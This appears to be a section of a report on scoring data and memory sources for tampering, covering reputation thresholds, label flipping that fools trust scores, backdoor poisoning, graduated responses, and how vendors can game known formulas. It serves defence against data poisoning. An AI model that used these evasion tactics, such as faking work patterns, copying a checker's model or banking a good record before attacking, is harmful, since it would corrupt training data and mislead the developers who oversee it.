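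*SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes a system that scores AI agents that write to a shared memory and blocks an agent from writing when its score falls below 0.3. Each agent starts at 1.0, gains up to 0.02 for good behaviour and loses up to 0.03 for bad behaviour. Each new event counts for less as the agent's history grows. By this formula, the system would block a new agent after about 40 contradictory entries. If scores can't exceed 1.0, it would block an agent with 500 earlier good actions only after about 250, so a long honest record gives an attacker considerable protection.

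*Reward-based Blockchain Infrastructure for 3D IC Supply Chain Provenance* (2024) simulated suppliers that turned bad after building up a reputation. A larger multiplicative penalty on their scores led to earlier detection.

In federated learning, a trust score can determine how much each participant contributes to the shared model. *FoggyTrust* (2026) reports that a new version of such a score helped against participants who sent corrupted model updates, but not against label flipping. Updates learned from flipped labels still look plausible and are consistent with one another, so the score can give them more weight than updates from honest participants.

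There is little evidence about how much weight each signal should get. In *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), AI agents audited the origin of datasets by scoring several signals of poisoning, then gave an overall verdict. Consistency with other datasets was the best predictor of a high-risk verdict, followed by statistical anomalies. The credibility of the people behind the data was a much weaker predictor. But the agents had seen all the individual scores before they reached a verdict, so the result shows how they weighed the signals, not which signals correctly identify poisoned data.

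### Matching the action to the score

The developer should first respond to the score with actions that are easy to reverse. The table gives one possible scheme for a score that is a probability of tampering. The cut-offs depend on how harmful false alarms and missed tampering would be.

| Chance of tampering | Action | Cost if the source is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | Continue random audits | None beyond the usual checks |
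| 1% to 10% | Relabel more of its work, starting with the labels that changed | Extra checks |
| 10% to 50% | Quarantine new batches and give older ones less weight | Delays and less useful data |
| Over 50%, confirmed by relabelling | Remove the source's data and retrain affected models without it | Lost data, lost income for the source and the cost of training |

Relabelling is the only one of these actions that also improves the score, because it produces new evidence. The developer can add the results to the source's record and recalculate.

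Methods that weight sources by their discrepancy or estimated Dawid–Skene accuracy automatically reduce the influence of bad sources. Reduced weight may not stop a backdoor that needs only a few hundred examples, so a suspected backdoor calls for quarantining the source instead, keeping its new batches out of training while the developer investigates. The developer can keep paying the source during the investigation so that honest workers don't lose wages over a false alarm.

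Retraining is the most expensive step, and it helps only if the developer knows which batches went into which model. Comparing small models trained with and without the source's data can help the developer decide whether retraining is worth the expense.

Even with the alarm set at 0.0025, each honest source has about a 12% chance of triggering it at least once in a year. A developer that permanently removed every source that triggered an alarm would therefore lose about an eighth of its honest sources every year, and whether a source remained would depend on luck as well as quality.

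A second test on fresh data reduces this loss. After an alarm, the developer could relabel another 385 items, which is enough for an 80% chance of catching a source that flips 10% of its labels, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The share of honest sources removed by chance would then fall to about 0.1% a year. A source whose staff honestly hold a minority view or misunderstood the instructions would fail again, so the developer should let it explain the disputed labels before removing it.

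Ye and Steinhardt's simulations also show that punishing too quickly can work badly. One of their rules immediately removed any agent whose report an automated checker rejected. It worked best in several settings where the bad agents had instructions to abuse the system. But in one setting it did worse than removing agents at random, and in another it removed about as many bad agents as the escalating penalties did and roughly twice as many good ones.

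### When sources know the formula

Vendors may learn how a developer scores them from contracts, appeals or former employees. Even without the formula, a vendor that sees which batches the developer rejects can estimate the threshold. Once vendors know what affects their payment, they have a reason to improve their scores instead of their labels. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

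Some signals are easy to fake. Suppose a source scores 0.90 for agreement, 0.95 for drift and 0.60 for its working pattern, because it submits labels faster than anyone could read the items. Under the minimum rule, its integrity score is 0.60. If its software waits before submitting each label, the working-pattern score rises and the integrity score becomes 0.90, even though the labels are the same.

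Prost worked out when the minimum rule limits this kind of gaming. The analysis assumes that each trick changes each signal by a fixed amount and has a fixed cost. If there is some weighted average of the signals that no trick can raise by more than it costs, then:

most a source can gain by gaming = its best honest signal − its worst honest signal

For the source above, this is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35. If no such weighted average exists, some combination of tricks raises every signal by more than it costs, and the minimum rule offers no protection. Copying a language model's answers could be such a trick if the checkers secretly use the same model, because it raises agreement and keeps the mix of labels steady.

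Adding signals doesn't necessarily make a score harder to game. The developer needs signals that no single trick can improve together, and ideally some that get worse when a source manipulates the others. For example, a source that has changed 50 labels from yes to no can restore its usual share of "yes" labels by changing 50 others from no to yes, but this lowers its agreement rate further.

Having independent checkers relabel a random sample of items still works when sources know the scoring formula, as long as they don't know which items the developer will choose. A source that flips labels can then raise its expected agreement only by flipping fewer labels or making fewer mistakes.
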